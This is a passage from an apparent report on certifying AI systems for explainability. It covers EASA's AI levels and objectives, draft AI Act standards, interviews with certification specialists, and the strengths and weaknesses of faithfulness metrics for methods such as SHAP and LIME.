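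### More authority, or more risk

EASA divides AI systems into levels, and its examples show that how much explanation users need depends on how much authority the system has.

| AI level | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: adds to what the user perceives | An improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design |
| 1B: helps the user decide | An assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to use the proposal in a decision |
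| 2A: cooperates on the user's task | Automatic configuration for the approach | Enough to work alongside the system |
| 2B: collaborates on a shared goal | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue over a plan |
| 3A: acts alone, but the user can override it | Drones, several of them under one person on the ground | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B: acts alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, as there is no user |

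Explainability is no longer required as a product feature at Level 3B, but EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to be necessary at every level. The certifier's need for this evidence is arguably greatest when no pilot is on board to notice a mistake.

Criticality, meaning how bad the consequences of a failure would be, is a separate scale. EASA expects it to be the main influence on how much development explainability a system needs. Depending on the objective and the assurance level, developers may have to meet the objective with an independent check, meet it without one, or decide for themselves whether to meet it. A Level 1A traffic display could be safety-critical, in which case the pilot might get no explanation while the certifier receives extensive documentation.

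EASA has so far kept machine learning out of the most critical functions. Issue 02 accepts no learned components at assurance levels A or B, the two highest for aircraft, or at the two highest software levels in air traffic management. The agency says it has limited experience and knows of no way to meet some of the harder objectives. This matches the finding, mentioned earlier, that conventional assurance can extend to some learned components up to level C.

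Below that limit, a project can still go ahead even if explainability falls short. Once the developer has planned its other work, it must judge whether it has met the explainability and learning assurance objectives well enough or whether the system needs an extra layer of protection. The company with the runway camera might add a conventional program that compares the camera's answer with satellite navigation and rejects it if the two differ too much. EASA therefore treats explanations as one way to reduce uncertainty, and other methods can partly replace them.

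### What EASA asks for as evidence and what as a function

The split between the two audiences does not line up neatly with the split between evidence and product functions.

| Objectives | Subject | Role |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | Audiences, needs and methods | Developer's evidence |
| EXP-04 to 07 | Confidence and monitoring | Product function |
| EXP-08 and 09 | Recording | Product function, which supplies evidence once the system is in use |
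| EXP-10, 12, 13 and 15 | Which outputs to explain, with what content, detail and timing | Developer's evidence, in the form of a specification for a product function |
| EXP-11, 14 and 16 | Clear presentation, adjustable detail, more on request | Product function |
| EXP-17 | Validity | Developer's evidence about a product function |
| EXP-18 | Procedures for handling the results of monitoring | Training and instructions |
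| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions | Product function |

No objective calls for the certifier to run an explanation method. Under the closest provision, the developer's organisation should ensure that outsiders can audit safety-related AI systems, "including especially the approving authorities". That would give a reviewer grounds to ask for access, but it doesn't specify whether access means reading the file, querying the model or inspecting its parameters.

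EASA has not settled this since. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to consider when they meet developers. The questions include what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence an authority needs, and what it can review directly.

### From a concept paper to rules

The AI Act leaves aircraft to sector law, so its requirements reach aviation through EASA's rules. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply across aviation.

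120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article for drone pilots, reports that the specifications cover AI Levels 1 and 2. It says operational explainability falls under DS.AI.170, a specification on human-centred design, and links it to Article 13 of the AI Act. If the final rules keep that arrangement, EASA will be able to assess explanations for the crew against a specification. Until now it has had only the objectives in a concept paper.

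EASA gave the trade press a similar account. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency calls operational explainability and human-centred design key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. It also confirms that the proposal limits how critical an AI system may be and prohibits safety-related systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. The ban on learning in operation helps anyone who relies on explanations, because an analysis done for certification still describes the model in the aircraft until a new version replaces it.

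The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, that would exclude most deep neural networks, since nobody can follow their processing in full. EASA's objectives would allow such a network at lower levels of criticality if the developer provided enough insight into it by other means. EASA's position seems more workable, but it depends heavily on explanations being valid, which the guidance covers in the least detail.

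The consultation on the proposal ended in February 2026. A second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic management. Until EASA adopts both, developers can work from drafts, guidance and whatever they agree with the agency for each project. Industry is also writing a standard, ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives its target date as December 2026.

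On 3 June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent.

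The treatment of explainability seems to have changed less than the scope. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the draft keeps the two audiences. Pilots are to get the right information at the right moment, while engineers, certifiers and investigators are to get a deeper technical view. For Level 3 systems, the draft introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. That system would have no use for explanations written for human readers.

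Issue 02 ruled out reducing the required assurance level for learned components, but according to mefby, a developer that demonstrates a net safety benefit could have the level reduced by one step, within firm limits. If the amount of development explainability continues to depend on criticality, a system that earned the reduction might also come with less evidence about how its model works. That trade is reasonable if the safety benefit is real, but the certifier would have less insight into the model when judging the benefit.

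In its recent summaries, EASA focuses mostly on explainability for users. In the September conference paper, it describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A good manual could supply much of that. The suggested questions for authorities mention explanations under the human role, alongside alerts and training, while the questions on AI assurance cover data, performance and robustness. A four-page paper for foreign regulators is weak evidence of what the final rules will contain, but nothing in it suggests that EASA plans to require more explainability evidence for certifiers than it did in 2024.

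The first approvals will probably involve modest systems. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. If that forecast holds, the objectives on operational explanations will matter mainly for Level 1B assistants over the next decade, and a virtual co-pilot that can justify its recommendations is still many years away.

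### Cars, a Swiss catalogue and an international guide

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 includes the optional pass/fail criterion for explanation methods mentioned earlier. For example, a car maker might require that its pedestrian detector respond mainly to the person and not to the zebra crossing underneath, and retrain the model if too many detections fail this test. EXP-03 requires a developer to document its methods but doesn't require a particular result.

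A criterion of this kind is still part of the developer's own evidence. The developer decides whether to have one, which explanation method to use and how many failures to allow, and the driver never sees any of it. But when the file includes such a criterion, a certifier has something specific to check, including whether the developer set the threshold before seeing the results.

In Switzerland, a certification scheme from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX addresses which methods to use, a question EASA leaves to developers. The scheme draws on 38 source documents and lists 95 technical methods for assessing AI systems. Only some of these are explanation methods, because the scheme covers reliability, safety and human oversight as well as transparency.

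A shared catalogue would help with the runway camera. If the company presented an obscure technique as the obvious choice, the reviewer would ask why it had passed over the listed ones. The catalogue would not establish whether a listed method gives faithful results for this particular network. The scheme also lacks the legal status of a harmonised standard, so a company that passes gets a certificate but no presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

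ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is devoted entirely to explainability. It describes approaches to explaining machine-learning models and AI systems, and gives guidance on which of them suit the objectives of different stakeholders over a system's life. It follows much the same steps as EXP-01 to EXP-03, from the audience to its needs to a method. The guidance is useful for planning, but it does not set requirements that a certifier could use to reject a product.

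### The European standard that could settle the AI Act's wording

For products that the AI Act covers directly, the important document is prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. It is being developed by CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations writing the harmonised standards for the Act. They are behind schedule, so in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

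Even after the standard is finished, a developer gains the presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Until then, the maker of a credit model has to decide for itself what it means for a bank to be able to "interpret" a score. The standard could require reasons for individual scores, or accept good instructions and error rates. It could also follow EASA's approach and have the developer define the need and choose the method.

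The wording of the transparency standard will matter most for biometric systems such as face recognition, because their makers can avoid assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards in full. If the transparency standard requires little, a developer could meet it with a superficial explanation of how its model works, and no outside certifier would review that explanation before the product went on sale.

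## What do specialists expect explanation methods to add to certification?

Technical standards leave most choices about explanation methods to developers and certifiers, so it matters how useful they find these methods. The most detailed evidence comes from 15 interviews that Fresz and colleagues held between January and March 2024. They recruited the participants in Germany, Austria and Switzerland through their own networks. They coded the answers inductively, taking their categories from what people said instead of fixing them in advance.

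*Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues from August 2024, covers the same interviews and lists the participants' employers. They include the inspection company TÜV SÜD, the credit agency Experian, the vehicle engineering firm IAV, the university hospital in Bern and several research institutes. TÜV SÜD is the only large certification company on the list, so most participants probably worked in areas related to certification rather than as certifiers.

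Fifteen people can supply a good range of arguments, but they are too few for the number who held each view to mean much. People whom explainability researchers already know are also likely to be more interested in explanations than the average assessor. The interviews predate the current generation of AI models. Participants already named the growing complexity of large language models as a problem, so their doubts that a model can ever be fully explained probably still hold, but their opinions of particular methods may be more out of date.

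### What they had used explanations for

Most participants considered explainability important, but few worked in organisations that routinely used explanation methods in development. Companies that commission AI from outside firms often see too little benefit in explainability to pay for it. Participants who used the methods wanted to catch errors before field tests, where problems cost far more, or to explain a model to colleagues in compliance and ethics. Some had vaguer aims, such as good publicity.

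Participants found it hard to tell which method suited which purpose, so people often picked whatever was easiest to apply. That favoured SHAP, which has free software and plenty of documentation, even though several participants had reservations about it. A certifier who finds SHAP charts in a technical file therefore shouldn't assume that the developer compared the alternatives.

The methods had worked well for finding errors, checking whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understanding the data. They had failed when the explanation did not suit its reader, when doctors and other experts had no time to study it, or when nobody knew what the right answer looked like. An explanation of a pedestrian detector is easy to check because the detector should respond to the pedestrian. But if a model predicts machine breakdowns from forty sensor readings, and engineers don't know which combinations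 come before a breakdown, they cannot tell whether the explanation shows a fault in the model or a real pattern they were unaware of.

A SHAP chart can miss what a model detected in data recorded over time. For example, a worn bearing may show up as a particular frequency of vibration, but SHAP usually scores individual measurements, and no single measurement contains a frequency.

Many participants doubted that explanations built into a product would earn users' trust, because the explanation method is itself a second black box and different methods can give different explanations of the same output. Some suggested training users instead. Others complained that researchers seem to assume people want a full explanation every time, whereas a doctor typically needs one only in particular cases.

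### A small piece of evidence, or hardly any

The participants split into two camps on certification itself. The sceptics expected explanations to add little, because a system passes by meeting performance thresholds, and sector laws such as the EU's medical device regulation already say what its maker must prove. They also thought the methods were not robust or complete enough. An explanation that covered everything a complex model does would be too complex to use.

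The more hopeful specialists were mostly people who had used explanation methods successfully. They reasoned that the purpose of safety work is to find faults early, so a method that finds them should count for something in certification. They wanted explanations to be one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors interpreting the results. They did not see the methods as a way to automate certification.

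The hopeful specialists may have learned something from experience that the sceptics had not yet learned. Or they may have worked on easier problems, such as images in which anyone can spot a suspicious heatmap. The interviews are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The two camps disagreed less than it seems, since neither expected explanations to establish that a model is safe. According to the white paper, explanation methods can reveal a bias but cannot guarantee that there is none. A certifier has reason to refuse approval if an explanation shows that a pedestrian detector relies on the zebra crossing, but a thousand heatmaps that look fine support approval only to the extent that the method would have exposed a fault. The dispute is therefore largely about how often explanation methods find the faults a model has, and experiments can answer that better than opinions can.

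Almost all participants thought that explainability could not truly be measured, or could be measured only through user studies. Technical metrics can assess some properties of an explanation, such as correctness, but readers may not understand a correct explanation. In user studies, people may like an explanation that misleads them. Yet the participants also wanted clear requirements for certifying AI, such as specific metrics. If they were right about measurement, explainability is poorly suited to a pass-or-fail requirement.

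When discussing how people will check AI in future, most specialists named methods other than explanation, including formal verification of particular properties, estimates of a model's uncertainty, checks against physical laws and the use of AI to examine AI. Several recommended simple, inherently interpretable models wherever possible, and one extreme view was that nobody should use AI in high-risk applications at all. Some placed hope in concept-based explanations and in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

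Vinuesa and colleagues, who proposed comparing explanations with physical laws, are more optimistic and see explainability as a possible route to formal certification. Their approach suits science and engineering, where physics provides an independent check on the explanation. It suits lending less well, because no law of nature determines how much a missed payment should count against a borrower. Vinuesa and colleagues also concede that a perfect model would not need to be examined this way, since it would never fail.

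### When honest evidence is false

The remark with the largest practical consequences is that certifiers assume the developer's evidence is correct. They have no established procedure for checking it. Until now, a developer who submitted a false circuit diagram had either made a mistake or lied. But a careful and honest developer who uses an explanation method as instructed can still submit false evidence, because sampling methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot guarantee a correct account of the model.

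Either the developer or the certifier has to take responsibility for the explanation. The developer could vouch for it, but according to the white paper, this is hardly possible with current methods. Otherwise, the certifier has to examine how the developer produced the explanation, which takes deep knowledge of both AI and explanation methods. EASA's validity objective leaves the responsibility with the developer.

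Some interview participants saw particular promise in letting people correct a model's explanations and using those corrections to train it further. This might well produce better models, but a developer could also train the model until its explanations look right, and the certifier would then learn less from them.

Another participant raised the uniformity and competent programmer hypotheses, the two testing assumptions that fail for learned models. Explanations don't obviously restore them. A SHAP chart for one loan applicant covers a single input, so using it to vouch for the model's treatment of similar applicants relies on uniformity again. A complete global explanation could show which applicants the model treats alike, but participants thought such explanations unattainable. A more modest suggestion was to write down the assumptions behind the model and the explanation method, which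 engineers often don't do even for the two hypotheses.

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, poses a related problem. Developers must prevent systematic faults with suitable methods and show that random faults stay below a maximum probability. Fresz and colleagues argue in the white paper that a black-box model fits neither category. Its errors would have to count as random because nobody can trace them to a cause, but the same opacity makes it impossible to prove that they are rare enough. This seems slightly too strong, since a tester can estimate an error rate without understanding the model if the test cases represent real use. For very rare and dangerous errors, though, the tester would need an enormous number of cases and good reason to believe that conditions will not change.

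### Who should decide how much explanation is enough

One criticism in the interviews was that bodies such as ISO, CEN and CENELEC are the wrong place to settle questions of explainability, because these are social as well as technical. This criticism applies to the European standard that may determine what "interpret" means in the AI Act. A technical committee is well placed to specify how developers should test whether an explanation is stable, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether a bank needs reasons for each score or only the error rates. If legislators leave "interpret" undefined, though, a committee's answer may be the only one developers have until a court rules.

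Another participant expected AI to change the basis of certification. At present, engineers derive limits from social values such as safety and show that a product stays within them. Since nobody can set such limits properly for AI, this participant thought regulators would have to judge by overall results and approve a driving system if it reduced deaths and injuries. Explanations would matter much less under that approach. They might still help a regulator notice that a system which saves lives overall is worse at recognising people in wheelchairs, although testing on that group could show this too.

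Another complaint concerned double standards. People often decide by intuition and justify themselves afterwards, and their justifications need not match their real reasons. On this view, explanation methods will also only ever produce justifications, because the real explanation is a chain of computations that no human can take in as a whole. Fresz and colleagues reply that the ideal is to summarise that chain correctly. The comparison with people is also weaker in certification than elsewhere, because a certifier can submit the same loan application to a model a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a loan officer, and a mistake in the model affects every customer of the bank.

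### What companies and certification bodies asked for

In a companion study, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) asked more generally how companies should prepare AI for certification. They spoke to certification bodies and developers, and polled employees whose work the new systems affected. They used the answers to design documentation forms, which they tried out on three applications.

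The employees wanted a say in development and comprehensible reasons for the system's outputs. Several certification bodies instead wanted developers to justify why a simpler model, or a solution without AI, would not be adequate. The AI Act does not explicitly require this. The maker of a neural credit model, for example, would have to show that a one-page scorecard performs worse. Such a requirement could remove more opacity than any explanation method, because some developers would find they had no good argument for the complex model.

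Brajovic and colleagues also advise developers to decide, before choosing a model, how much explanation a use requires. Most post-hoc methods lack formal guarantees, so a use that requires correct explanations may be limited to interpretable models.

*AI Certification*, a later summary of both studies by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, reports that the industrial partners came from car making, finance and food manufacturing. The partners treated the AI Assessment Catalogue, a guide from another Fraunhofer institute, as a de facto standard, but they found its roughly 160 pages hard to use and more suitable for a final assessment than for development. They wanted specific tools and performance thresholds, and had high hopes for the coming standards.

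Those standards are behind schedule, and some developers are using the catalogue in the meantime. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes using the catalogue to assess facial emotion recognition software, and cautions that this is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act.

*KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act* (Kutz, Göbels and colleagues, 2023), a third Fraunhofer publication, reports similar views on thresholds. Eight specialists from manufacturing, education, consultancies and trade associations described what companies need. They asked for metrics that show when a system handles a risk well enough to be certified. They also wanted certification to require only the technically necessary minimum, and thought everyone would have to accept some remaining uncertainty. A duty to supply "adequate" explanations, with no test of adequacy, would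 suit these companies badly.

These studies share several researchers and a largely German setting, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent surveys would provide. Certifiers' views are still poorly documented, even in more recent work. *From Obligation to Specification* (July 2026) combines a survey on the AI Act's requirements with ten interviews, again mainly in Germany and through the researchers' own network. The interviewees were five industry practitioners, such as requirements engineers and project leads, and five academics.

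Fresz and colleagues conclude from the interviews and the companion study that certification will rest mainly on analysing the processes developers use to build AI. The interviews only partly support this. Doubts about explanation methods are not a reason to choose process checks in particular, and the alternatives that participants favoured, such as formal verification, examine the model itself.

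In November 2024, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, published a 28-page guideline in the form of a questionnaire. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, the guideline is based on the idea that only a process-oriented approach can make such devices safe, and it sets specific requirements for processes but none for products. An assessor who follows it would look at how a manufacturer develops and monitors its model, but would have no fixed standard for the explanations the model must provide.

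Process checks also have a limit. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that a company's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not show that any particular system complies with the AI Act. A lender could hold that certificate and still sell a credit model that marks applicants down for their postcode, and someone would have to examine the model to find that out.

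## Can a certifier measure whether an explanation is good enough?

To fail a product for poor explanations, a certifier needs a way to score them and a passing threshold. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications with automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but few of the measures had a clear threshold for a good result. Policymakers had not set one either when Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found no consensus on what counts as a valid explanation.

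Most specialists in the German-language interviews doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability. But some properties of an explanation are easier to test than others.

### Complexity, stability and faithfulness

Complexity is the easiest property to test, because a certifier can count the inputs or rules in an explanation. SHAP gives every input a number, so complexity metrics for SHAP usually measure how strongly the total is concentrated in a few inputs. These metrics agree only partly. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of models that read documents and found correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 among three complexity metrics, while a fourth had little or no correlation with the others.

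To test stability, an assessor changes the input slightly, computes the explanation again and measures how much it has changed. For example, if adding one euro to an applicant's income barely moves the credit score but switches the main reason given for it from income to postcode, the explanation is unstable. With methods that rely on random sampling, the assessor can also repeat the run on the same input and check whether the explanation changes.

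An explanation can be short and stable and still be wrong. For example, a tool that gave "income" as the reason for every decision would score perfectly on brevity and stability, whatever the real reasons were.

Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. In some tests, researchers scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes, since a heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. More often, they alter the inputs and see how the output changes.

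### A removal test, step by step

Suppose a credit model uses ten inputs and gives an applicant a score of 0.30. The explanation ranks missed payments, existing debt and postcode as the most important inputs.

1. Record the original score, 0.30.
2. Replace the three top-ranked inputs with neutral values, such as the averages for past applicants, and leave the other seven alone.
3. Run the model again. The score is now 0.55, so it has moved by 0.25.
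4. Go back to the original application, replace three inputs chosen at random, and note how far the score moves. Do this 50 times.
5. Count how often the top-ranked inputs moved the score further than the random ones. If they did so 45 times, the explanation has a win rate of 90%.

Many tests stop at the third step, but a change of 0.25 means little if replacing any three inputs would change the score as much. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared tests with and without the random sets on 120 combinations of model, task and metric, using the model's own written reasoning as the explanation. The verdicts differed in 53 cases, and the test without random sets was more favourable in 49 of them. In one case, the reasoning steps scored 0.95 on the test without random sets but beat random steps only 19% of the time.

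The test also works in reverse, by keeping the top-ranked inputs and removing the rest. Basu and Chakraborty use the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text, the model gives 0.50. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the model gives those two words alone 0.72. They therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal, which is more than 46 of 50 random sets preserve.

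### When the altered input is the problem

A two-word review is unlike most of the text the model learned from, so its score may reflect the odd input as well as the missing words. To check this, Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted words with words from other reviews instead of deleting them. The same explanation of the same prediction then preserved only 39% of the signal, and its win rate fell from 92% to 68%.

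The choice of removal method can decide whether an explanation passes. Across seven language models and four tasks, switching the method moved 5 of 28 results across a 55% pass mark. In the most extreme case, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%.

Similarly, replacing an applicant's income with the average but keeping a very large mortgage creates an applicant unlike any in the bank's records. Removing an input can also change the output too little. If the model receives both salary and income tax paid, deleting the salary may change almost nothing, because the tax figure contains much the same information.

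For images, the tester must choose what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that this choice determines which explanation method scores best, even for a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs. Methods such as Integrated Gradients score best when the pixels are set to zero, whereas adding random noise favours a different group. The replacements they tested either left useful information in the image or produced images unlike the training data. A developer who may choose the replacement can therefore pick one that gives their explanation method a better score.

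Researchers have tried to repair the test, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two attempts. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. ROAD avoids retraining and corrects for the fact that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. Retraining is awkward in certification because the retrained model is not the one on sale. Basu and Chakraborty make a similar objection to a method that fine-tunes the model first, and recommend using two removal methods on the unmodified model. For one model on the sentence task, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5%, and this agreement is much better evidence than either figure alone.

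### Do faithfulness tests agree with one another?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the inputs that the explanation names. Sufficiency is how well the score holds up when only those inputs remain. Infidelity compares the changes that an attribution predicts with the changes that occur:

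infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the two-input credit model from the SHAP example, SHAP gave the inputs equal weight, +0.15 for income and −0.15 for postcode. But removing income alone lowers the score by 0.10, while removing postcode alone raises it by 0.20. The explanation would therefore score worse on a test that removes one input at a time, even though its Shapley values are exact. The infidelity measure gives a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, for each removal, but the formula does not set a limit for acceptable error.

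Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise mostly because it is unclear what the explanation means. "These inputs mattered" could mean that the output depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it, and better measurement won't show which meaning was intended.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the credit-use figure was wrong,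 the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the factors that contributed most to the score, but poor if it means the changes that would most help the applicant. Regulation B does not settle which meaning applies, so a certifier would have to choose one before any faithfulness score could count as a pass.

Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on 17 metrics and found strong correlations among five measures of faithfulness. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Most explanations scored zero on monotonicity because slight noise was enough to fail the test. The researchers used the same replacement values throughout, so their results do not show that the five measures would still agree if those values changed. An earlier benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth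 and colleagues, 2024), covered 17 methods and 20 metrics and found a high risk that conflicting metrics would make rankings unreliable.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task in which they know what each input contributes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used pictures of artificial birds made of parts such as wings and a beak. They removed one part at a time and recorded how the model's output changed. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resembled those used in training. They also turned the birds' outlines into time series and built a separate test on tables of numbers.

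Researchers scored nine explanation methods by how closely the importance each method assigned to each input matched the input's true importance, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Data | Best result | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white images | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Tables | 0.98 (Gradient) | 0.56 | 0.60 |

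KernelSHAP, a common method for approximating SHAP values, failed almost completely on the time series, where it treated each moment as a separate input. This fits the complaint from the interviews that SHAP can miss patterns over time. The settings may explain some of the poor results, since KernelSHAP used only 25 samples per image.

The near-perfect 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because Gradient calculates almost the same thing as the measure it was tested against. For the tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined an input's true importance as the change in output when that input drops by one hundredth of its range. Gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change. KernelSHAP instead measured the effect of setting inputs to zero, and it scored lower partly because of that difference. The known answer in such a test depends on how the tester defines importance.

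Such benchmarks can still expose a bad tool. A certifier could reject time-series explanations from a method that scores 0.01 on artificial data until the developer shows that the method works better on the real product. A good score is weaker evidence that a method works, because a bank's network and customer records are unlike a synthetic table with three columns.

### A score for the AI Act

The scoring framework in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property, divides by 5, and weights the result by how strongly an article seems to require the property. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. Within each group of properties, such as faithfulness, the score is:

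group score = Σ(λ × property score) / Σλ

The total is the unweighted average of the group scores. A method gets a total only if it produces the right kind of explanation. For example, a method that only describes the model as a whole gets no total for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions.

The table works through Article 86 for SHAP, LIME and Anchors, a method that explains a decision with a short if-then rule.

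| Property under Article 86 | Weight | SHAP | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no irrelevant inputs | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Misses no relevant inputs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Faithfulness** | | **1.0** | **0.70** | **0.4** |
| Stability | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Robustness** | | **0.8** | **0.33** | **0.2** |
| Brevity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Complexity** | | **0.6** | **1.0** | **0.6** |
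| **Total** | | **0.80** | **0.68** | **0.40** |

The paper gives totals only for the three best methods under each provision, so LIME's 0.40 was calculated for this report from the paper's formula and ratings.

Anchors ranks second among the eligible methods, although it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the framework treats as mandatory. Its brevity makes up for this low rating. That may be acceptable in a guide to choosing tools, but a certifier would normally want a minimum rating for each mandatory property.

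The scale also inflates the scores of weak methods. A method that lacks the property entirely is rated 1 and still gets a score of 0.2. If the scale started at zero, SHAP would score 0.75 and LIME 0.25. The order would stay the same, but LIME would no longer meet a pass mark of 0.4.

The framework's property ratings have the weakest support. The researchers asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed all of them after reviewing the literature. The final ratings are expert judgements of how the ten methods compare. To check the framework, the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but they did not vary the ratings. They gave SHAP 5s for faithfulness on the assumption that its values are exact, and they acknowledge that approximations such as KernelSHAP can do worse. In the synthetic time-series test, KernelSHAP did far worse than LIME, the reverse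 of the framework's order.

Above all, the framework rates methods in general. Two banks that use SHAP would get the same 0.80 even if one had set it up badly and gave its customers false reasons. The paper warns that the scores are not proof of legal compliance. The scores could help a developer shortlist methods, but a certifier would still have to test the product's explanations.

### A threshold, a procedure or a user test

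A certification scheme could set a numerical threshold, such as a win rate of 90% on a thousand loan applications. Different certifiers could then apply the same rule with little effort, provided the scheme also fixed how many inputs to remove and what to replace them with. But developers will optimise for the score, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) already describes a way to generate explanations by optimising a removal-based score. This is a problem because such scores measure faithfulness imperfectly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods. A certifier could make the score harder to game by testing with a removal method that the developer did not know in advance.

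A low threshold is easier to defend than a high one. Basu and Chakraborty found that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50% under the deletion test, so random words usually did better. A certifier could reject explanations that do worse than random words under two different removal methods, without deciding how good an excellent explanation must be.

Alternatively, a scheme could require a procedure without requiring a particular result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends testing with several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) offers a template for recording what a metric is meant to measure, what evidence supports it and which property takes priority when metrics conflict. The procedure could also include simple checks. For example, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon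 Set* (2026) checks that changing the top-ranked input moves the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same amount.

This suits the current science better than a single number, and it makes selective reporting harder. But a developer could follow every step, report that its explanations are poor, and still pass. EASA's objective on documenting explanation methods has the same gap. The scheme would have to state which results require the developer to fix the product or justify leaving it unchanged.

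In a user test, people use explanations to complete a task. For example, loan officers might read explanations of several decisions and then predict how the model will treat a new applicant. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates this idea by having an evaluator predict a model's behaviour in situations that the explanation did not cover. When an AI agent explained the model's actions, its answers scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.08 for faithfulness. Cautious explanations can also score better on this test, because a few simple claims give the evaluator easier predictions to check.

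Asking users whether an explanation seems sensible would be a poor substitute for a faithfulness test. On the sentence task, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important. If a bank shows explanations to borrowers, a certifier would therefore need a user test to check whether borrowers understand the reasons, and a faithfulness test to check whether the reasons are true.

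## Do explanation methods find faults that ordinary tests miss?

The best reason for certifiers to look at explanations as well as accuracy figures is that a model may rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that lead it to the right answer in the available data but have nothing to do with the task. Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because developers tend to take the test cases from the same source as the training cases, so the shortcut works in both. Explanation methods have exposed some famous shortcuts, but they have done less well when researchers planted faults in models and asked people to find them.

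### Horses, X-rays and skin lesions

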